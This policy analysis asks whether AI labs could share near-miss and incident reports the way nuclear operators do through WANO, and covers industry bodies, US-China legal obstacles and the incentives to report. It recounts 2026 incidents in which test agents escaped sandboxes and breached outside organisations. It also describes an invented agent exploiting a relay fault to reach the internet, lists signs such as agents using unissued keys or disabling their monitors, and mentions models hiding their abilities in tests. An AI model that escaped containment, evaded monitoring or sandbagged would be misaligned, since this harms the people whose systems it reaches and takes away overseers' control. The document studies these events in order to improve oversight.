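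The Forum has published little about how members use the channel. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), a paper on antitrust law, remarked on the lack of detail. The Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, says that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it doesn't give the number of reports or an example of one lab fixing a fault because another had warned it.

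The best-documented information sharing through the Forum is directed against competitors outside it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three labs share information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the output of a rival's model without permission. OpenAI confirmed that it takes part. The labs have a safety reason to share this information because, as Meserole told the subcommittee, a copied model can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. They also have a commercial reason, as US officials reportedly estimate that adversarial distillation costs American labs billions of dollars a year in profit.

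Rivals can share this kind of information easily. A lab that reports an attempt to copy its model by distillation admits no mistake and gives the other members no advantage over it. In the condition for when a lab benefits from reporting, K (the harm if the report leaks) and g (the advantage to competitors) are therefore both close to zero. A lab would find it much harder to report that its own model had got out of a test, so cooperation over distillation is weak evidence that labs would report such an incident.

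### Where a near miss would go

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguished three activities that people often confuse:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After an event that meets set criteria | While the lab is dealing with the incident |
| Who takes part | Labs, researchers and governments | The lab and a government authority | The lab's own teams and outside helpers |
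| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the damage |

The Forum treats near misses mostly as a matter for voluntary information sharing. It argues that a broad legal duty to report would make serious incidents harder to spot among trivial ones and make labs more guarded with each other. It also warns that labs will share less if telling a competitor about a problem creates a duty to tell the government. WANO's defenders make much the same argument for keeping its files from regulators.

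WANO's event reports don't fit any of the three columns in the Forum's scheme. They are compulsory, like incident reports, but they go to other operators in confidence, as in information sharing. The scheme has no place for a compulsory, confidential report from one lab to another, although such reports between operators are the central part of the nuclear system.

The agreement's three categories have a similar gap. Suppose a model escapes a test because someone misconfigured the test network. The lab could describe the model's hacking skill as a capability of concern, but it is less clear that the agreement covers the misconfigured network, which is a fault in how the lab works. Other labs would need to check for that fault most of all.

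| | WANO | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Almost every nuclear operator in the world | Six American companies |
| Event reports | Compulsory if the event meets written criteria | Voluntary |
| Duty to act | Members must carry out SOER recommendations | None in the published terms |
| Peer review | Every four years | None |
| Published count of reports | Some years, such as 2,352 in 2014 | None |

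The lack of a duty to act may matter as much as the lack of reports. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median score was 18% and the best was 34%. A company that matched the best score on each criterion would get 54%. These policies are public, so the labs could already have copied each other's. They evidently need information less than they need pressure to improve, like the pressure INPO's grades put on chief executives.

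Forum membership may bring a little of this pressure. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on their promises to the US government. The Forum's six members took the top six places, each with at least 60%, while the average was 53%. But the scores counted only what companies had publicly disclosed by the end of 2024, and large companies have more staff to write disclosures.

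### Testing each other's models

The closest thing to a peer review so far took place in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Felstead cites it as an example of the direct cooperation that an association like the Forum can't easily provide. Each lab ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, and each relaxed some outer safeguards to allow the tests. Both published their results that August. Anthropic reported that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, helped simulated users do harm more readily than its own did. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in some tests of factual accuracy.

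It took some courage for the labs to publish a competitor's weaknesses under both companies' names, and WANO has never done anything like it. But the labs examined products, whereas WANO's reviewers examine the people who run a plant. Nobody from OpenAI spent two weeks at Anthropic watching staff set up a dangerous test or asking why they had skipped a step, so the exercise would not have revealed a fault in a test network.

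Outside evaluators might find such a fault. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting them, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* reports that both companies said the evaluators would have "employee-like access". Evaluators who work inside a lab for months should see more than a WANO team does in two weeks, and the lab can't prepare for them as it could for a visit on a known date. They also don't work for a competitor, so the lab has less to lose by showing them unreleased models.

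The evaluators would not do everything a peer reviewer does. A shift manager who has reviewed another plant takes what he learned back to his own, but an evaluator at Anthropic can take what it learned to OpenAI only if the same organisation works at both labs and both let it compare them. The pledges are also only a few weeks old, and much depends on who chooses the evaluators and whether they can publish a finding the lab dislikes.

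### The test incidents of 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed that their own models had reached outside companies during tests.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic's models reach outside organisations during tests |
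| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models breached three organisations |
| 5 August | Meta discloses an incident |
| About 19 September | Google discloses an incident |

The April date comes from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and OpenAI's July dates come from its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The dates of the events at Meta and Google are unclear.

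Meta and Google named the same contractor, Irregular. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) discloses that Irregular sells security testing to AI labs and governments, and that three of the paper's authors work there. Knowing the contractor's name isn't enough to tell who made the mistake, since a lab may have approved the set-up or given the wrong instructions. But labs that use the same contractor can share a fault, just as every RBMK reactor shared a control-rod design.

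The labs seem to have known less about their own incidents than one might expect. Hugging Face disclosed the breach four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers then quickly identified similar incidents that had not been "previously discovered or disclosed". Anthropic may therefore not have known in April that there was anything to report.

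Whether an early confidential report could have prevented repeats depends on when each lab noticed its own incident:

| When the later incident happened | What a confidential report could have done |
|---|---|
| Before any lab had noticed an earlier one | Nothing |
| After a lab had noticed one, but before the news was public | Perhaps prevented it |
| After the news was public | Supplied technical details that the public account left out |

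The best argument for a WANO-style report is that if Anthropic had noticed its first incident in April and told the other labs at once, OpenAI would have had at least ten weeks to check its test environments before its agents reached Hugging Face in July. OpenAI might still have ignored the warning, as Tepco ignored the flood at Blayais.

Rivalry between the labs would have given Anthropic little reason to stay silent, because a report about a badly isolated test reveals little about how to build a better model. So g is small even between direct competitors. The obstacle is K, because a leaked report could bring lawsuits and investigations. S, the loss a lab suffers from an accident elsewhere, turned out to be real. In September the European Union and 20 countries called for international oversight of the most capable models, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident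 reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Such oversight would also cover labs whose models had never escaped.

By late July, a report would have been more useful for finding old incidents than for preventing new ones. A body like WANO could have written to every lab on 20 July to ask whether models under test could reach the internet and whether the logs showed that any had. If it had allowed eight weeks for answers, as WANO did after Fukushima, they would have been due on 14 September. That was only a few days before Google's disclosure, so the deadline might not have produced answers much sooner. But the letter would have reached labs that never thought to look, and labs that found nothing would have had to say so.

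If the contractor noticed the incident first, it could have warned all its clients even sooner, on the same day, unless its contracts barred it from telling one client about another's incident. The Forum's members are labs, so a contractor can't send a warning under the Forum's agreement.

Government reporting did not fill the gap. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of 18 September, notes that California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons between developers. The public learned of the recent incidents from the labs, companies the labs' agents had breached, independent researchers and government testers.

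GovAI wants compulsory reporting to cover near misses, including those during training, testing and a lab's internal use of its models, whereas the Forum argued in May that voluntary channels usually suit near misses better. The summer's events support GovAI's position, though not decisively. The Forum's channel had existed for sixteen months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but outsiders can't tell whether any member had used it to warn the others. GovAI takes the Forum's worry about candour seriously and proposes trials of "safe harbor" rules to protect labs that report early. It also recommends that labs preserve certain data and make agents easier to trace to their developers. These recommendations may matter most, because a lab can't report an escape it hasn't noticed.

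### Bodies that others have proposed

An information sharing and analysis centre passes warnings about cyberattacks between companies in one industry, such as banking. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) proposed one for AI. Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society, who ranked information and incident sharing as the second most important priority for AI security. A typical centre would help labs and other companies defend themselves against attackers. It would not inspect labs or make them fix problems, and labs might tell it little about their own mistakes. Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels, which he thinks would be faster than building new institutions, though he has an interest in protecting one of those channels.

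A proposal called SAFE (Shared AI Findings Exchange) is closer to WANO's event reports. Members of an alliance led by the chip company NVIDIA published it on 4 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Companies would report AI incidents and near misses in confidence, analyse them together and turn the lessons into tests and guidance that others could use. No single company could control the findings. SAFE would not punish anyone, and its draft principles do not require anyone to report or act. The alliance has more than 120 organisations, so a lab might reasonably fear that a confidential report would leak.

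Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body with more authority, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that it is modelled on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. The new body would set rules for reporting incidents, support outside testing of models before release, and accredit auditors. The group has not decided whether the body should run tests itself, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of assessments.

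The comparison with FINRA makes the plan sound stronger than it is. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the business, and a government regulator oversees it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a body without government oversight, which the three companies hope to launch by early 2027. If this body can't penalise a lab, it will depend on pressure from other chief executives, and even INPO needed the regulator's help at Peach Bottom. The new body could also shut out smaller competitors by writing standards that only its founders can afford to meet.

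Antitrust law is another risk for any body run by competitors. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. Sharing reports of failed tests is very different, but Felstead argues that the possibility of a case can deter labs from cooperating. In the accord they signed at the White House on 29 September, six AI companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Center for AI Safety thinks the accord could serve as the antitrust waiver Amodei has asked for, though it is voluntary and a court might not treat it as a waiver.

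An institute like INPO would have more power over labs if they needed its approval to get insurance, as American nuclear operators in effect do. Trout proposes the insurance part of this, with one specialised insurer, ideally owned by its policyholders, covering a few major AI developers against catastrophes. As with the nuclear insurer NEIL, each member would help pay for the others' accidents, which would raise S. Trout doesn't expect the labs to set this up themselves, so governments would have to require the cover. The insurer would also have to set premiums for kinds of accidents that have never happened. And if a frank report raised a lab's premium, the lab would have a new reason to keep quiet, so the institute would need to keep near-miss reports separate from the data used to set premiums.

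Independent auditing would do more for people outside the industry. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts check labs' safety claims using confidential records, interviews with staff and access to the models themselves. The audits would cover the whole company, including its internal use of models, which is close to what a WANO team and a corporate review cover together. The paper describes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading labs. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the lab only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

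Boards and executives would get the full audit report and the public a summary, so outsiders would learn more about a lab than WANO tells them about any plant. A separate body would accredit the auditors and could withdraw its approval from lenient ones. But audits alone would not share one lab's lessons with another, and a lab would probably be more guarded with an auditor who publishes than with a colleague from another lab.

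Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested on 28 October that interested countries and other parties start a small trial exchange of reports on AI incidents and near misses, with common categories and secure channels. He pointed out that governments and businesses that use AI models see failures that the developers don't. If reports travelled mainly between governments, though, they could face the same delays as the nuclear incident reports of the 1980s.

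All of these proposals would also have to address open models, which anyone can download and run. In June, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to the next, and that the worm could change its strategy as it spread. Matias and Zhang are more worried by this demonstration than by the Hugging Face breach. WANO can reach nearly all power reactor operators because there are only about 125 operators, but nobody has a list of the people running open models. Most of the models that Chinese labs release are open.

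## Whether American and Chinese labs could do the same

The Frontier Model Forum has no Chinese members, so a warning that an American lab sends through it won't reach a lab in Beijing that uses the same testing tool. The argument for a joint body is that Soviet and Western operators exchanged event reports through WANO even though their governments did not trust each other. On this argument, American and Chinese labs need not wait for their governments to trust each other before they share warnings.

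The argument has six premises:

| Premise | How it stood for nuclear operators |
|---|---|
| Labs suffer from one another's accidents | True, and most obvious after a major accident |
| Labs can separate safety lessons from commercial and military secrets | Mostly true for power reactors |
| The law lets labs exchange those lessons | True while both governments allowed it |
| Governments will neither read the reports nor use them | False for the Soviet ministry, which was itself the member |
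| Labs agree on what to report | True once WANO had written criteria |
| Peers can check that reports are complete and that labs act on them | Partly true, even with peer reviews |

WANO has lasted even though the Soviet state could read its reports and peers could never fully check them. A body for AI labs might survive similar weaknesses, but it could work only if labs had a reason to report and were allowed to.

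### Criticism of the nuclear comparison

Many scholars think AI is too unlike nuclear technology for such comparisons to be useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and summarises the objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the risks, and nobody knows how fast it will develop.

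Much of the work in the review concerns weapons, arms races and treaties. Some of the objections are weaker when AI labs are compared with companies that run power plants. For example, the leading role of private companies complicates a treaty between states but makes an association of labs easier to imagine. The disagreement about risks is a bigger problem. After Chernobyl, nobody had to persuade a nuclear operator that a reactor could explode, whereas some AI researchers doubt that their systems could cause a catastrophe. Speed is another problem, because WANO reviews a plant every four years and a lab may replace its best model several times in that period. Lessons about how to run a test should stay useful for longer than lessons about one model.

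Hatz defends comparing AI to nuclear technology on other grounds, saying that the comparisons give people terms for describing rivalry between states, show which policies failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These benefits are a good reason to study WANO, but they don't depend on AI closely resembling nuclear technology, so they aren't evidence that labs could copy it.

The most useful similarity is that few companies are involved. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested that international rules for the most capable AI could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, because training such models takes huge, visible data centres and scarce chips. That estimate assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more computing power. An association of ten labs would be easier to run than WANO, which has 125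 members, but it would not reach people who download and modify open models.

### Whether one lab's accident hurts another

An AI lab might well profit from a foreign rival's accident, whereas no American utility won customers from the Soviet nuclear industry after Chernobyl. If a Chinese lab's agent shut down a hospital, some businesses would switch to American models, and American officials would have a new argument for supporting their own labs. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent already makes a similar argument. On 20 November 2026 he said that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A Chinese lab could also hope to gain from an American failure.

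An incident at one lab may benefit its competitors if people blame that company's carelessness, but if they blame AI agents in general, every lab faces new restrictions. The calls for international oversight after the Hugging Face breach were about AI agents in general. An escaped agent can also do damage in any country. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

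Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that a government with little time and information might mistake another country's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. This danger hardly arises with reactors, but it gives AI labs on both sides a real interest in preventing each other's agents from escaping. They have much less interest in helping a rival fix a fault that only makes its product unreliable.

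### Separating safety lessons from secrets

Nuclear operators could discuss how to train a crew or trace a malfunction without explaining how to build a bomb. But helping Soviet civilian plants might also have improved Soviet military reactors.

In AI, safety information is harder to separate from information that could help a rival or cause harm. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists four dangers of cooperating with a rival state on AI safety. Cooperation could make harmful AI more capable everywhere, strengthen the rival's strategic capabilities in particular, expose sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, explains why safety work can have such effects. Testers need methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities, and someone who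 wants to misuse the model could use the same methods.

Thurnherr considered what information the British and American governments' AI safety institutes might share with similar institutes in other countries, and judged definitions of an AI incident safe to share by default. Detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies were not, because they might help someone steal a model, though less detailed versions might be acceptable. Belfield's list of the institutes in the network consisted mostly of American allies and did not include China. If detailed cyber incident reports are too sensitive to share with allies, an American lab is unlikely to send them to China.

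The best reply is that labs can choose subjects that involve few secrets. Jeffrey Ding studied when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and when it did not. According to Hatz's summary, he found that more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, since each side risked exposing sensitive information. A lab could easily explain a wrong setting in a test network, but it would be harder to explain why a model tried to leave the network, and a good explanation might reveal how the lab had trained the model.

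Labs could probably exchange reports about test set-ups, access permissions and failed alarms. They probably couldn't share information about training or what a model can do, so their reports would leave out part of what makes an escape serious.

### Export controls, competition law and Chinese rules

AI labs face more specific legal obstacles than the visas nuclear operators needed to visit each other, and it is unclear how several of these rules would apply to a near-miss report.

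American export rules cover technical information as well as goods, but generally not information that its owner has published. Keeping reports confidential, which makes operators candid with WANO, could therefore bring an AI lab's report under export controls. Whether the lab needed a licence would depend on what the report contained and who received it. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Z.ai, a leading Chinese lab then called Zhipu, to its Entity List, so an American company needs a licence to send it any technology that the export rules cover.

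Washington is also tightening its controls. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The rule does not concern safety reports, but it is unlikely to encourage a lab's lawyers to take risks over China.

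Competition law is a problem even between two American labs. Felstead discusses concerns about restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets, and sharing competitively sensitive information. A near-miss report raises only the last concern, unless the labs also agree to hold back their models until they have fixed the fault, which might look like restricting output. American regulators' joint guidelines on how competitors may collaborate have not represented their position since 2024. Anthropic has asked regulators to say which kinds of safety coordination they allow.

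For Chinese labs, the clearest obstacle is a set of 2021 regulations on security flaws in network products, which forbid giving details of an undisclosed flaw to any foreign organisation or person other than the product's provider. The Data Security Law of the same year restricts sending "important data" abroad, and the law on state secrets is broad. A Chinese lab might not know before sending a test log to San Francisco whether an official would later object.

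Governments could make exceptions for safety reports, as they already do in cybersecurity. The controls on hacking tools that the Commerce Department adopted in 2021 exempt technology shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. China's regulations let the finder of a flaw tell the product's provider, even a foreign one, and the provider can then repair the flaw and publish a warning. Gekker and colleagues want research on safe-harbour rules that would protect companies sharing safety information in good faith.

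Until governments make such exceptions, the safest lawful way for an American or Chinese lab to share a safety lesson with labs in the other country is to publish it. A confidential exchange like WANO's would probably need permission from both governments, so the premise that American and Chinese labs could do the same is the weakest of the six.

### If governments read the reports

A Chinese lab could not promise an American one that the Chinese government would never see its reports. The 2021 regulations require companies to tell the industry ministry about flaws in their own products within two days. Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the government has broad authority over technology companies. American labs could not promise secrecy either, because courts and congressional committees can demand their documents.

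Either government might also use a report against the lab that sent it. Xiao writes that China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. An American lab that told a Chinese competitor about a fault would have reason to fear a similar response.

Labs could deal with this by assuming that both governments will read everything. Before reporting a fault, a lab would repair it and warn the makers of any shared tool, so that the report would be of little use to an attacker. The lab could also leave out its name. WANO names the plant so that members can ask it questions. An anonymous system would therefore need an office, perhaps in a third country, that knew who had sent each report and could pass questions on. Even then, a reader who knew which of ten labs used a particular tool could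 often guess the sender.

Labs that wrote their reports this way would not need governments to stay out, so the argument does not depend on that premise. But the reports would be less frank than WANO's.

### Agreeing on what to report

WANO's members work from written criteria, while AI has several competing definitions of a serious incident. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses the OECD's definition. California's SB 53 refers instead to a "critical safety incident", and its coverage depends on how much computing power went into a model. Many governments have no reporting rule. The study found 27 provisions that required or recommended some form of reporting, and 78 cases where it confirmed there was none. Australia and the United Kingdom had 45 and 44 AI provisions in total, but only two each on reporting serious incidents.

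Near misses are harder to define than accidents because they leave no damage to measure. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses reporting arrangements partly by whether they explicitly cover near misses and "precursors of major risks", but two labs could easily disagree about what counts as a precursor.

They don't have to settle that before they start. Engineers could begin with events that anyone can recognise in a log:

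- an agent under test contacts a system outside the test environment
- an agent uses a password or key that nobody gave it
- an agent turns off or alters the software that monitors it
- staff discover that the monitoring had not been working.

This list would miss subtler problems, such as a model that hides its abilities during a test. But WANO also started small and later added peer reviews and compulsory recommendations. Definitions are among the safest things to share in Thurnherr's scheme, so this premise should be the easiest to satisfy.

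### Checking what a lab reports

WANO's reviewers spend at least ten working days inside a plant. American engineers who did the same at a Chinese lab might see unreleased models, and both governments would suspect them of spying or of giving something away. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that even auditors from a lab's own country can't yet rule out serious deception.

Labs could still check on each other in some ways from outside. Anyone can download an open Chinese model and test whether a promised repair works, which no utility could do with a foreign reactor. The joint body could send every lab the same test for a known fault and ask for its result. When an incident became public, members could ask whether the lab had reported it to the body.

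Each country could use its own reviewers for checks that need access, applying common criteria, somewhat as WANO's regional centres do. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few auditors could see the most sensitive material on site under strict non-disclosure terms, and that AI software could summarise records too sensitive to share directly. A Chinese lab would then have to trust what American reviewers reported about an American lab.

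These methods would identify a lab that never reported anything. They would not catch one that reported small faults and concealed a large one, but WANO can't reliably catch that either. The greater loss would be foreign reviewers, who can notice problems that people used to a lab's practices overlook.

### When reporting would pay

The condition for nuclear operators, D × S > q × K + g, also applies to labs. The amount a lab expects to save by preventing an accident elsewhere (D × S) must exceed the expected harm from a leak (q × K) plus the advantage to competitors (g).

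These numbers are again invented. Suppose an accident elsewhere would cost an American lab $20 billion, and the lab's report lowers the chance of such an accident by 0.01 percentage points. The report has a 2% chance of leaking, which would cost the lab $500 million in lawsuits, investigations and delayed products. Competitors gain an advantage worth $200,000.

| Case | Gain from reporting | Expected cost | Net |
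|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $2 million | $10.2 million | −$8.2 million |
| Legal protection cuts the harm from a leak to $100 million | $2 million | $2.2 million | −$0.2 million |
| Fewer readers cut the chance of a leak to 0.5% | $2 million | $2.7 million | −$0.7 million |
| Both protections | $2 million | $0.7 million | +$1.3 million |
| No protection, but the report is five times as useful | $10 million | $10.2 million | −$0.2 million |

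With these numbers, reporting is worthwhile only with both protections, though a very useful report is almost worthwhile without either. A joint body should therefore begin with faults in tools that many labs share, where one report can prevent the most accidents.

Removing details about the model lowers g, but saves at most $200,000 in this example. Removing details matters far more for other subjects. A report that revealed a training method worth $50 million to a rival would not be worth sending, even with perfect secrecy elsewhere.

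The result also depends on S, the lab's own loss from an accident elsewhere, which is uncertain when the labs are in rival countries. If the American lab expected a Chinese accident to bring it $18 billion in new business, its net loss would be only $2 billion. The report would then be worth $200,000 to it, less than the $700,000 it would cost even with both protections.

Legal protection could bar anyone from using a lab's report as evidence against the lab, though regulators could still investigate the event. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recommends liability protection for developers that disclose AI-enabled attacks, along with secure channels for sharing attackers' methods. An American rule would not bind a Chinese ministry, so each country would need its own.

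### An invented near miss

Suppose an American lab is testing an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the open internet. The lab runs the sandbox with a free tool that many other labs use. The agent needs to download software, so the tool passes its requests through a relay that should accept only one approved address, but a fault makes the relay accept any address after a request times out. The agent discovers this and fetches a file from an outside server to help with its task. The alarm fails, and an engineer notices the traffic nine hours later, with no harm done to anyone.

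The lab decides to warn a Chinese lab through a joint body. It can't send its engineers' full account, so it edits it:

| Detail | Sent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's name, the version and the fault | Yes, once a repair is available | Every user of the tool needs it |
| A harmless test for the fault | Yes | Readers can check their own systems |
| What the traffic looks like in a log | Yes | Readers can search for earlier escapes |
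| Why the alarm failed for nine hours | Yes | Other labs may have the same weakness |
| The model's name and abilities | No | They have commercial and perhaps military value |
| The task and the agent's reasoning | No | They could reveal how the lab trains and tests its models |
| The owner of the outside server | No | The lab warns the owner separately |

Several people then have to clear the report:

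1. The lab's security staff confirm the repair and tell the tool's developers.
2. Its lawyers check contracts, competition law and the risk of a lawsuit.
3. An export-control specialist decides whether the lab needs a licence.
4. The joint body's office removes the lab's name and translates the text.
5. The Chinese lab decides whether it must tell a ministry.

If the lab needs a licence, the warning could arrive months late. A standing exception for reports in an agreed format would remove most of that delay.

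The Chinese engineer who reads the report can install the repair, run the test, search old logs and check whether her own alarm has the same weakness. But she can't tell how capable an agent must be to discover the fault, so she doesn't know which of her lab's earlier models to worry about. She could ask through the joint body's office, but the American lab would probably decline to answer.

If a Chinese lab had found the flaw first, the 2021 regulations would probably have stopped it from warning the American lab until the flaw was public. It could have told the tool's developers, who could then have published a fix. The American lab would have learned about the relay that way, but not about the nine hours when nobody noticed the traffic. The failed alarm was a problem with how one lab worked, so the tool's developers would have had no reason to report it. Lessons of that kind are the main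 thing a body like WANO could add to ordinary security warnings.

### Contacts between researchers

Staff from American and Chinese labs already meet to discuss safety. In May 2026 Singapore hosted a scientific meeting that led to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum sat on the steering committee with several senior Chinese scientists.

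The Consensus's priorities include shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents. A companion report describes how developers manage the risks of agents, based on the developers' own accounts. The contributors also thought that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, which is a good reason to share practice as well as research. But the Consensus deals with science, not policy, and does not oblige any lab to report a near miss. It is closer to the visits between nuclear plants in the early 1990s than to WANO's event reports.

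These contacts are fragile. According to Xiao, American and Chinese researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet directly, and they need to be able to do so without fearing consequences for their companies or their future travel. Xiao recommends meeting online or in third countries.

Xiao also reports that an open model from Z.ai helped contain the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Anyone can download the model, so the responders did not need Z.ai's cooperation. Like a published warning, it was useful abroad without a confidential agreement between labs.

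### The channel between the governments

In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, two years after the previous one. After their summit in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for the two governments to communicate about incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

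In a November speech, Bessent said that either side would be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents, and that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

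Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks. Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed that a human must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this. There also seems to be no public confirmation that the dialogue held its planned November session. The presidents were due to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

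Bessent is responsible for both cooperation with China and restrictions on it. He has met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, to set up a dialogue for the two countries to warn each other of AI threats. His department also helped write the November rule on remote access to chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

The experts in VOA's report expected modest results but saw some value in talking. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship could produce. He still thought talking could help both governments understand the risks. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution did not expect a breakthrough either, but said even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Paul Triolo,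 a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought the channel could be useful in tense periods, provided both sides protected sensitive information.

A more basic problem is that the governments may have little to send. Triolo said that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Lee and Hedlin point out that no US federal law specifically requires this, that bills to require it have stalled in Congress, and that the White House accord of September sets no deadlines for reporting. The Commerce Department's testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million. China has stricter rules for companies but divides supervision among several agencies and has no specialised central body for AI safety.

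Most near misses would probably not qualify for the channel anyway. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expects it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo suggested a lower threshold, an agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. The agent in the invented case might meet that threshold, depending on where the outside server was, but a crisis line would still be an odd way to share the lesson about the alarm.

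### Whether labs would need government cover

In September 1986, five months after Chernobyl, states adopted a convention on giving each other early notice of nuclear accidents. The American and Soviet governments set up their joint committee on reactor safety in 1988. So by the time operators founded WANO in 1989, both governments had accepted that their nuclear engineers could talk to each other.

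AI labs would need at least as much permission. A Chinese lab would take a serious risk by sending confidential reports abroad without official approval, and an American lab would have to explain to Congress why it was helping a Chinese competitor. The two governments could give permission without running the joint body. Each could publish a short list of what labs may send, exempt those reports from licensing, and promise not to punish a lab for sending them.

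Permission tied to diplomacy may not last. The official dialogue on AI lapsed for two years after May 2024, and a new quarrel over chips or Taiwan could end it again. Governments could reduce this risk by putting the permission into their ordinary export and data rules, which would stay in force if the talks stopped. Official approval might also make each side suspect that the other's intelligence services were behind the reports. That suspicion is harder to avoid, though Soviet and American operators cooperated despite it from the start.

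Supporters can reply that the first steps are small. Xiao proposes that relevant agencies in each country begin by naming emergency contact points, which could grow into something more formal. Meanwhile, labs could publish warnings about faults in shared testing tools and explain how to detect and fix them. This would not require a new organization, and labs in either country could use the warnings the same day. But labs are unlikely to publish honest accounts of why their own staff took hours to notice a fault.
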